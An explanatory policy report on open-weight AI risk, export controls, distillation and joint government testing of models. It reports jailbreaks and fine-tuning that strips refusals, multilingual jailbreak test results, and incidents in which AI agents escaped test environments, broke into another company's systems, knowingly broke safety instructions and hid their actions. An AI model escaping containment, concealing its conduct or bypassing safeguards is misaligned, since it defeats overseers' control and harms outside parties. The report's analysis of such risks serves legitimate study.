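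A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can correct it, ban the people exploiting it or switch the model off. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can at most ask websites to stop offering them (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). Existing copies still work, and their owners can pass them on. The developer also can't see what people do with the model on their own machines.

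Safeguards don't survive a release very well either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train the model a little further until it complies. This sometimes takes only minutes, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy describes how a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI took a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards, told it he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered. (The story doesn't show whether the answer was correct, or whether it went beyond what a university library holds.)

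People get past the safeguards of closed models too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that probably no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It tries to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop and to catch the people who use them, so it keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days. Anthropic can do this only because Fable runs under its supervision.

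A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets everything a public release would have given away. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and concludes that companies would need government help to keep out the most capable states. Secrecy therefore protects a model better against ordinary criminals than against governments. Spies also want methods and designs. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with undisclosed ties to Chinese companies, of stealing files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers.

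### Marginal risk

A criminal who asks a model for help could often have found the same help elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what closed models, older tools and published information already allow. Their assessment has six steps. Here are their answers for the use of open-weight models to find flaws in software.

| Step | Answer in 2024 |
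|---|---|
| Who would do what? | Hackers, small groups or states would search for flaws automatically |
| How large is the risk already? | Attackers have long had automatic search tools, some of them free |
| What defences exist? | Several layers of security, scans by the software's owners, rewards for reporting flaws |
| What do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding this way |
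| How easily can defenders respond? | They can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems |
| What does the answer assume? | That defenders keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them |

They rated this marginal risk as low. They rated the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people as high, because open image generators had already let people with no skill make vast numbers of them. The generators ran on ordinary phones and laptops, and nobody had a good defence.

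For biological weapons, they cited two studies in which a language model gave people little more than they could already get from the internet, but that evidence is now old. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed models whose biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts.

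The size of a marginal risk depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a month with older tools, 140 when they can also misuse closed models, and 150 after a company releases an open-weight model. The release has added 10 attacks, although AI as a whole has added 50. If another company then releases an equally capable model, it adds almost no attacks, because criminals already have one. A company that expects a rival to publish something similar can always call its own marginal risk zero, and if every company reasons this way, the 10 extra attacks happen without any company taking responsibility for them.

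Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, had already suggested that researchers ignore the argument that somebody else will publish soon, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the better question for a government or a professional body, though a single company that follows this rule may have rivals that don't.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

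Shevlane and Dafoe mainly asked whether a publication would help attackers or defenders more. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more. The maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw without the publication. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the maker first and the public later.

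A paper that makes it easier to produce a dangerous virus can be much more useful for attack than for defence, because defenders would need to develop a vaccine and give it to millions of people, and an attacker would not. Developing the vaccine may take years, and scientists may fail, as they have with HIV.

Much AI misuse is also hard to patch, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. A software update can't stop people trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor the calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they consider only security and not benefits such as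 faster science.

They also considered who gains from each thing a researcher might publish. People who could have made a discovery themselves gain little, and people who can't understand it gain nothing, so the main beneficiaries are in between. A new idea helps strong laboratories that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker programmers, and weights help people who could never have paid for the training. This is a good reason to treat weights more cautiously than papers, at least when the worry is ordinary criminals, but a rival state with its own laboratories may learn more from the paper.

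The reassuring answer about software assumes that programmers can write patches about as fast as other people find flaws, and that users install them. But a hospital with an old scanner may never install them.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

By late 2026, attackers were using open models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

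In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful attacks with open models. This makes that answer out of date, but it doesn't overturn their whole assessment. Some attackers bought resold access to closed models instead, so keeping models closed evidently didn't hinder them much, and an organisation that installs its patches still has most of the protection it needs. The extra risk from open models in this area now looks real, but it seems to be mainly that people who were already vulnerable will be attacked more often.

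Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before release by removing cyberattack material from its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor. The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model (9.5 points out of 57.5). A likely reason the score didn't fall further is that finding flaws draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

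### What defenders gain from open models

Defenders can use open-weight models on material they can't send to anyone else. A bank can search its private code for flaws on its own computers, and a hospital can do the same without exposing patients' records. Low prices also help, since a small organisation may have to check a lot of old software. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for preserving a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

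Kapoor and colleagues add that dependence on a few models is a security risk. They compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors used in a large share of the world's computers. If thousands of companies build on one closed model, a single jailbreak may work against all of them, and if the owner withdraws the model, they all lose it.

Open weights protect users against a model being withdrawn, but they don't guarantee a variety of models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Singapore's national model, K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates and a model published by the city of Rio de Janeiro all build on Alibaba's Qwen. A weakness in Qwen could turn up in all three, but because the weights are open, their developers can look for it and repair their own versions.

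### American export law and the order against Anthropic

American export controls cover information as well as goods, but they make a broad exception for anything already public. The official rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, exempts unclassified technology and software once anyone may obtain them and pass them on. Posting them on a public website is enough, as is sending a manuscript to a journal or a foreign co-author with the intention of publishing it. The Linux Foundation relies on this rule in its guidance on open-source software.

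Under this rule, an AI company may need a licence to send private weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them worldwide. The Biden administration issued controls on some closed weights in January 2025 but excluded published weights, as *The open weight paradox* explains. The Trump administration withdrew those controls that May.

The government could narrow the exception, which already excludes some encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Excluding dangerous weights would probably face a free-speech challenge. In the 1990s American courts sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, but judges may not treat weights as speech, since they are billions of numbers that no human can read.

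The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic tested the law's power over models that a company has not published. On 12 June 2026, the department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Any such access required a licence (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

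The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor, that other public models could find them, and that defenders did this kind of work every day. If that account is right, the government took a defensive tool away from domestic companies to stop foreigners from using an ability they could get elsewhere. But nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the model. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, if it did so under a clear and transparent law.

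*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. By then other developers had made use of the episode. On 13 June Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and advertised the model as free from borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this and similar releases as responses to the order. Z.ai is very unlikely to have trained a model that quickly, so the order probably affected the release's timing and advertising at most. They are more convincing in their broader argument that a foreign company that has seen a model become unavailable for 18 days has a good reason to keep one it can run itself.

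### Voluntary testing, with an exemption

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a much gentler arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They also work with officials to choose those partners, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences before the public release. The order rules out using this process as a compulsory licence.

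The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers could decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that a government store of sensitive model details would attract spies. MacCarthy calls the system voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses has to worry about export controls. The June order against Anthropic makes this concern credible.

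The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Three people familiar with it told POLITICO that it would not apply to open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models from American companies. It is less clear whether the exemption also covers Chinese models, and in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the things the public did not know.

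MacCarthy argues that open models should be reviewed for the same reasons as closed ones, because they also pose risks in ordinary use. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a badly configured test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and apparently would not have to put it through the review that a closed version would face. There is a reason to test an open model with its safeguards off, which is that the public will soon have it in that form. This answers the usual objection that testing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them.

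A stronger argument for the exemption is about competition. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models without slowing China. This is a persuasive argument against a ban, but a month of testing is a much smaller burden, particularly for a company the size of Meta.

Banning a model that failed its test wouldn't stop people abroad from downloading copies already in circulation. MacCarthy argues that a ban could still reach Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies, and that most people wouldn't look for an illegal model elsewhere. This argument is more plausible for a model with trillions of weights, which needs a rack of expensive chips, than for one that runs on a laptop. A ban would do little against a foreign government.

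### Chinese models in American companies

American officials also worry that American businesses have come to depend on Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

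A company that runs Kimi or Qwen on its own servers need not send any data to China, so the report's security concern depends partly on how companies use the models. Hidden faults are harder to rule out, because a developer could train a model to write insecure code in rare circumstances, and users who have only the weights might never notice. The chairs' narrower recommendations suit this risk, since a hidden fault would do more damage in a power station's software than in a restaurant app. Publishing the training data would make such faults easier to look for, but most American open-weight developers also keep theirs secret.

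Other officials have considered going further. An article in Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". It also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies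 in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

Both governments therefore leave published work largely alone, but they differ on online access. The Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of Claude as an export, whereas the Chinese draft covers a company that deploys a restricted model overseas but not a foreigner who uses one through a website or app. Under the draft, a Chinese company could keep selling online access to its best model abroad but would need permission to install it there. How much the draft affects future open-weight releases depends on how "simplified" the licensing is. If officials routinely approve releases, little will change, though they will have gained the power to block one.

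### The dispute over distillation

A company can copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is not in itself illegal, and laboratories routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products, so a rival that does so breaks a contract and may also have to open accounts under false names. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

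On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* quotes an unnamed American official as saying Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

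The American and Chinese governments are partly talking about different things. Distillation is a standard technique, as China says, but that doesn't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts. It seems likelier that distillation made a modest contribution to Chinese models than a large one. Other laboratories reproduced much of DeepSeek's reasoning method without copying OpenAI's models, and Chinese companies have published useful methods of their own. Outsiders can't measure the contribution exactly because the companies keep their training data secret. American companies also took books without permission, and the writers of those books may have little sympathy for complaints about distillation.

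The dispute also makes outside scrutiny harder. A model's written reasoning is especially valuable for distillation, and OpenAI gave competition as one of its reasons for hiding the full reasoning of its o1 model from users. This also keeps the reasoning from researchers who want to know how the model reached a dangerous answer. Companies that watch for unusually large numbers of questions may also block academics, whose large experiments can look much like distillation.

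### Between full release and secrecy

A developer can delay a release, limit it to selected people or leave dangerous knowledge out of the model.

| Approach | What it protects | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Gives defenders time to prepare | The model's behaviour at first, the weights later | A rival may release something similar during the delay |
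| Weights for vetted researchers | Keeps the model from casual misuse | Chosen researchers can study its internals | One leak makes it public |
| Vetted access on the owner's servers | Keeps the weights in one place | Chosen researchers can run deeper tests than customers can | The owner can end the access |
| Filtered training data | Limits misuse even after release | Anyone can study the weights, but often not the filter | Users can put some of the knowledge back |

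OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was an early example of releasing a model in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe recall that before OpenAI had finished, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Such a delay lasts only as long as the developer's lead. Moonshot also released Kimi K3.1 Pro in stages, perhaps unintentionally. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, outsiders could test the model and Moonshot could still withdraw it.

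Twelve days gives defenders little time. If a model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software and programmers can fix 200 a month, a 12-day delay leaves more than 900 for attackers. Fixing them all would take five months. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and this lag works like an unplanned staged release if defenders get the closed models early and use them. The trusted partners in the June executive order would have such a head start.

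Meta's first Llama model is the usual example of the risk of sending weights to selected people. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. A developer can avoid this kind of leak by having researchers work with the model on its servers. They could fine-tune the model there, examine its internal activity and switch off its safeguards without holding a copy.

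Filtering is the only one of these measures that keeps working after the weights are released. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data for models with about seven billion weights. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than it takes to undo ordinary refusal training. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so giving a filtered model a search engine makes it less safe.

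That result looks better than Moonshot's, which makes sense because a model that has never read certain specialised papers can't easily work out what was in them, whereas a good programmer can work out a lot about breaking programs. Filtering therefore seems best suited to biology, where defenders gain least from openness. Delay suits hacking skills better, because defenders can use the time to fix weaknesses. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, argues for combining technical safeguards with better preparation in society and common standards.

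Filtering also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a developer removed from the training data. They can measure the filtered model's remaining knowledge, but they need to see the data or the filter to find out whether, for example, the developer removed harmless medical research by mistake. A developer could show both to a few trusted testers without publishing a catalogue of dangerous documents. The testers would have to finish before the release, because nobody can correct a filtering mistake in copies that people have already downloaded.

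## How governments test and assess AI together

Governments want to know what foreign AI models can do, but few have enough specialists to find out alone, so they share the work. Government institutes measure AI jointly by running the same tests and comparing results. Scientists from many countries can also review existing research together and report what it shows. Political cooperation is more about aims and rules, which governments negotiate through meetings, agreements and organisations.

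| Kind of work | Example | What it produces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint measurement | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Test results and better testing methods | How much risk is acceptable |
| Joint review | International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel | A summary of the evidence | Anything that only the companies know |
| Political cooperation | World AI Cooperation Organization | Promises, common rules, help for poorer countries | Whether a particular model is safe |

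### The network of government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably also played a part, since the British and American institutes had both dropped the word "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The new name is accurate, though, because the members mostly work on how to test models.

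The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, having just finished its first guide to best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is mainly for private evaluators who run existing tests and have a computer mark the answers.

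The guide's most useful advice is that, for a fair comparison, evaluators should always mark two models' answers by the same rules but need not always give both models the same instructions. A company that wants to know which model works better with its standard instructions should use those for both. A government that wants to know the most each model can do should look for the instructions that suit each one, a process called elicitation. The guide also recommends checking automatic marks against human judgement on a sample of answers.

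The guide doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, the interpretation of results, or tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether an agent would try to get out of a test environment. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing AI agents to other publications, though the network plans to work on those next.

### Testing two models in ten languages

The network had already run three joint exercises by then. In the second, in early 2025, the institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. All ten members except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes what each participant did.

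The institutes started with 699 English prompts from three existing collections. Of these, 251 were attempted jailbreaks, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. The institutes created more than 6,000 new prompts by translating the originals, sometimes only in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

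Singapore's institute then gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and had a third model judge whether each answer was acceptable. People at the institutes also judged the answers. Kenya's reviewed the answers in Kiswahili, for example, Australia's those in Mandarin, and Canada's those in Cantonese and Telugu. Where a person and the AI judge disagreed, the person's judgment was final. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, in a slightly different computing environment.

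One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent, but the report doesn't identify which was which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's tests, jailbreak prompts worked on one of the models 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English.

The Japanese team also compared the AI judge with people on 400 answers from each model.

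| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Also unacceptable according to the AI judge | 41 | 11 |
| Missed by the AI judge | 40 | 19 |

The AI judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted, but an institute that relied on it alone would have put Model 1's failure rate at about 10 per cent instead of 20. Across the languages, the judge most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

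The real gap may be wider than these figures because the Japanese annotators could see the AI judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In the third exercise, the organisers kept those verdicts on a separate sheet.

### Why the institutes disagreed

When an English answer and its equivalent in another language got different verdicts, the model's answers differed in substance more than 80 per cent of the time. The remaining mismatches came from the people judging the answers.

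One prompt asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement. The models gave much the same answers in English and French, but the English evaluator thought them too vague to act on and the French annotator did not. In some Mandarin cases, a model repeated a password from the prompt, apparently by accident. The Chinese-language evaluator counted this as a successful attack, while the English evaluator did not. The Korean institute's four reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts.

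Better guidelines could settle most of these cases, but not those that depend on national law. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in his work ended 50 years later, so the request was harmless in Canada, but British copyright in the poem lasts until the end of 2035. Two careful annotators could therefore reach opposite verdicts that are each correct under the law they applied.

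Translation also caused problems. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which made the request sound innocent. A difference between the two scores would partly reflect the translator's word choice. If each institute had tested one language on its own, it might well have attributed all these differences to the model.

### Testing agents, and what open weights allowed

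In the third exercise, in July 2025, the same nine members tested AI agents. According to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that a closed model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks involving fraud or private information, and a smaller open-weight model in about 23 per cent. Both figures are rough because there were only 156 tasks in each language and many runs failed for technical reasons.

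In a separate set of hacking tests, Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open-weight models and changed one setting at a time. Making word choice more random worsened one model's results but hardly changed the other's, probably because the second model's other settings already ruled out unlikely words. Doubling the amount of text the first model could use on a task made almost no difference.

Luck affected the results a good deal. On one set of 79 hacking tasks, the second model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will report a score of about 30 per cent. An institute that allows ten, and counts a task as solved if any attempt works, will report about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). Both numbers are correct, but a minister comparing them would think the institutes had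 tested different models. Faults in the test computers also interfered with the tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports them in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed.

Open weights made this kind of work much easier. Each institute could run an identical copy of a model and change any setting, which the owner of a closed model may not allow.

Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were not frontier models, so in the language exercise the institutes learned more about testing than about the most dangerous systems. Testing those systems usually requires a company's help. For example, OpenAI agreed to let the American and British institutes jointly test o1 before its release in December 2024.

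It is unclear whether the unpublished American testing framework restricts this kind of sharing. An allied institute could presumably be one of the trusted partners who get a model early, but it has no right to early access. Export law is a more definite obstacle. While the June order against Anthropic was in force, a British government tester would have needed a licence to use Claude Fable 5, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without one. If the US government often issued such orders, its allies could end up knowing more about the best Chinese models than about the best American ones.

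### Two scientific reviews

Joint tests cover only a few models and tasks. For a broader picture, governments rely on two groups of scientists who review what others have found. One wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), the latest in a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025.

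| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser | The General Assembly appointed the members, who serve in a personal capacity |
| Control of the content | The experts | The panel, without UN review or approval |
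| Subject | Abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military |

The panel has a stronger claim to represent the whole world because every UN member could vote on its membership, though the United States voted against the list of members. The safety report covers a narrower subject and has more authors. Bengio leads one group and helps lead the other, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

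Both depend mainly on published research and on what companies choose to disclose. Neither can force a company to hand over its records.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's task as recording where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. The panel released it on 1 July, just before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report covers seven areas, from the economy to human rights. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing abilities. The panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time it is clear.

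Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes the report as saying, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is less alarming than it sounds, because hardly any complex software comes with such a guarantee. The panel's more important point is that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating, and a few weeks later the panel had a serious case to study.

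### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident on 21 September. The accompanying announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers didn't intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. The panel concluded that all three were present in the incident.

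The panel drew two lessons. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The one it considered more serious was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

The panel did not say in its announcement which of OpenAI's records, if any, it had seen, but some of this can be established without them. Outsiders can be confident that the break-in happened, because Hugging Face is a separate company that can examine its own systems. The break-in in turn shows that the agents were capable of the attack and that OpenAI's containment failed. Published experiments on other models also support the general claim that training can produce unintended goals.

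The cause of this attack is much harder to establish from outside. Investigators would need the agents' exact instructions, a record of what they did at each step, details of their training and the number of similar runs that ended without trouble. OpenAI's training would look badly flawed if agents tried to break out in one run out of ten, but if they did so once in 100,000 runs, the failure to contain a rare event would look like the more urgent problem. The panel recommended learning from industries such as aviation, but it has no power equivalent to that of air-accident investigators, who can open the flight recorder.

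In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They thought it had focused too much on loss of control and too little on corporate liability, an area with a long track record. They also criticised the panel for choosing this incident as its first case and for not being open about how it works.

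This criticism is partly fair. A company is responsible for the environment in which it tests an agent, whatever the agent's goals, and a court could hold it liable without first working out why the agent misbehaved. But the panel did identify the security failures, and it is not supposed to recommend particular policies, which may be why it said little about liability. The two explanations are also compatible. Better containment might have stopped these agents, but it would not remove the goals that led them to attack, and a more capable agent might get past it. The panel could answer the complaint about opacity more easily, by publishing a list of the evidence it examined for each brief.

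### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The UN panel advises governments but doesn't negotiate for them. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it is based. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organization's stated aims are to help countries develop and use AI, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and bring their rules and technical standards closer together.

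These aims will appeal to governments of countries with no frontier laboratory and few AI chips. The testing network has ten members, mostly rich, and can do little to help Laos or Zambia train engineers. China can also offer these governments very good models to use immediately, because its companies publish the weights.

Critics see the organisation as a way for China to increase its influence, spread its standards and compete with bodies in which Western countries have more say. They also doubt that a government which censors its AI companies will promote open debate about AI's risks. Some see little need for another organisation when the UN already has a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

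Some evidence supports the worry about standards. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite a World Trade Organization agreement that requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. They argue that Chinese participants largely pushed certain standards through an international body, and that the agreement in practice let China impose them on foreign companies. But they call such misuse the exception, and note that companies and governments elsewhere also promote standards that suit them. A better test of the new organisation will be whether its members can use its help with American or European models as freely as with Chinese ones, and whether they can publish unwelcome findings about any of these models.

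### What rivals can safely share

The governments of the United States and China have cooperated little on AI. They held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues ask where the two countries could cooperate more on technical AI safety without harming either side.

They consider four dangers. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival more than oneself. It might also expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then assess four kinds of work for these dangers.

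| Work | Example | Why the risk can be low | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used for training | It confirms a claim that one side has already made | Inspectors may learn about chips or security, and a hidden flaw may allow cheating |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | It writes down what both sides already know | Each side may push rules that favour its own companies |
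| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or computers | General testing software gives little away | A partner may misuse the computers or tamper with the software |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of a model's abilities | Tests for bias or false statements need no secrets | Test methods can reveal or improve dangerous abilities |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easiest to share, and they point to similar cooperation between cold-war rivals. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since both sides were safer if neither had an accident. The later Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. AI inspections could be limited in the same way, letting inspectors confirm the size of a training run without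 seeing the model.

The objection to sharing evaluations is that they may help developers make models stronger, even though measuring a model doesn't. Good testers have to find the most a model can do, and whatever they discover may also be useful to its developer. For example, asking a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions, and developers later built the same idea into their products. Suppose American testers find instructions that raise a model's score on a hacking test from 40 to 70 per cent. If they share the instructions, a Chinese laboratory may get a similar gain from its own models without having to find the instructions itself. Sharing only the test would still help a laboratory that wanted a model to be good at hacking, because it could use the score to measure its progress. The questions may also reveal which attacks a country fears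 most.

This is a strong argument against sharing tests of hacking or weapons skills with a rival, but a weak one against sharing tests in general. The network's members already make such a distinction. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous questions and details of successful jailbreaks. The network's public guide includes advice on elicitation, but leading laboratories on both sides already know most of the general techniques. They could still learn from each other only through the specialised tests, which the institutes keep private anyway to prevent contamination.

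Testing models in several languages would be a good way for rivals to start working together. It needs native speakers, and most of the prompts in the network's exercise came from public collections. Australia tested Mandarin because no Chinese institute belongs to the network. Researchers in China could have corrected the translations and said how an answer would sound to readers there, without either side having to show the other a frontier model.

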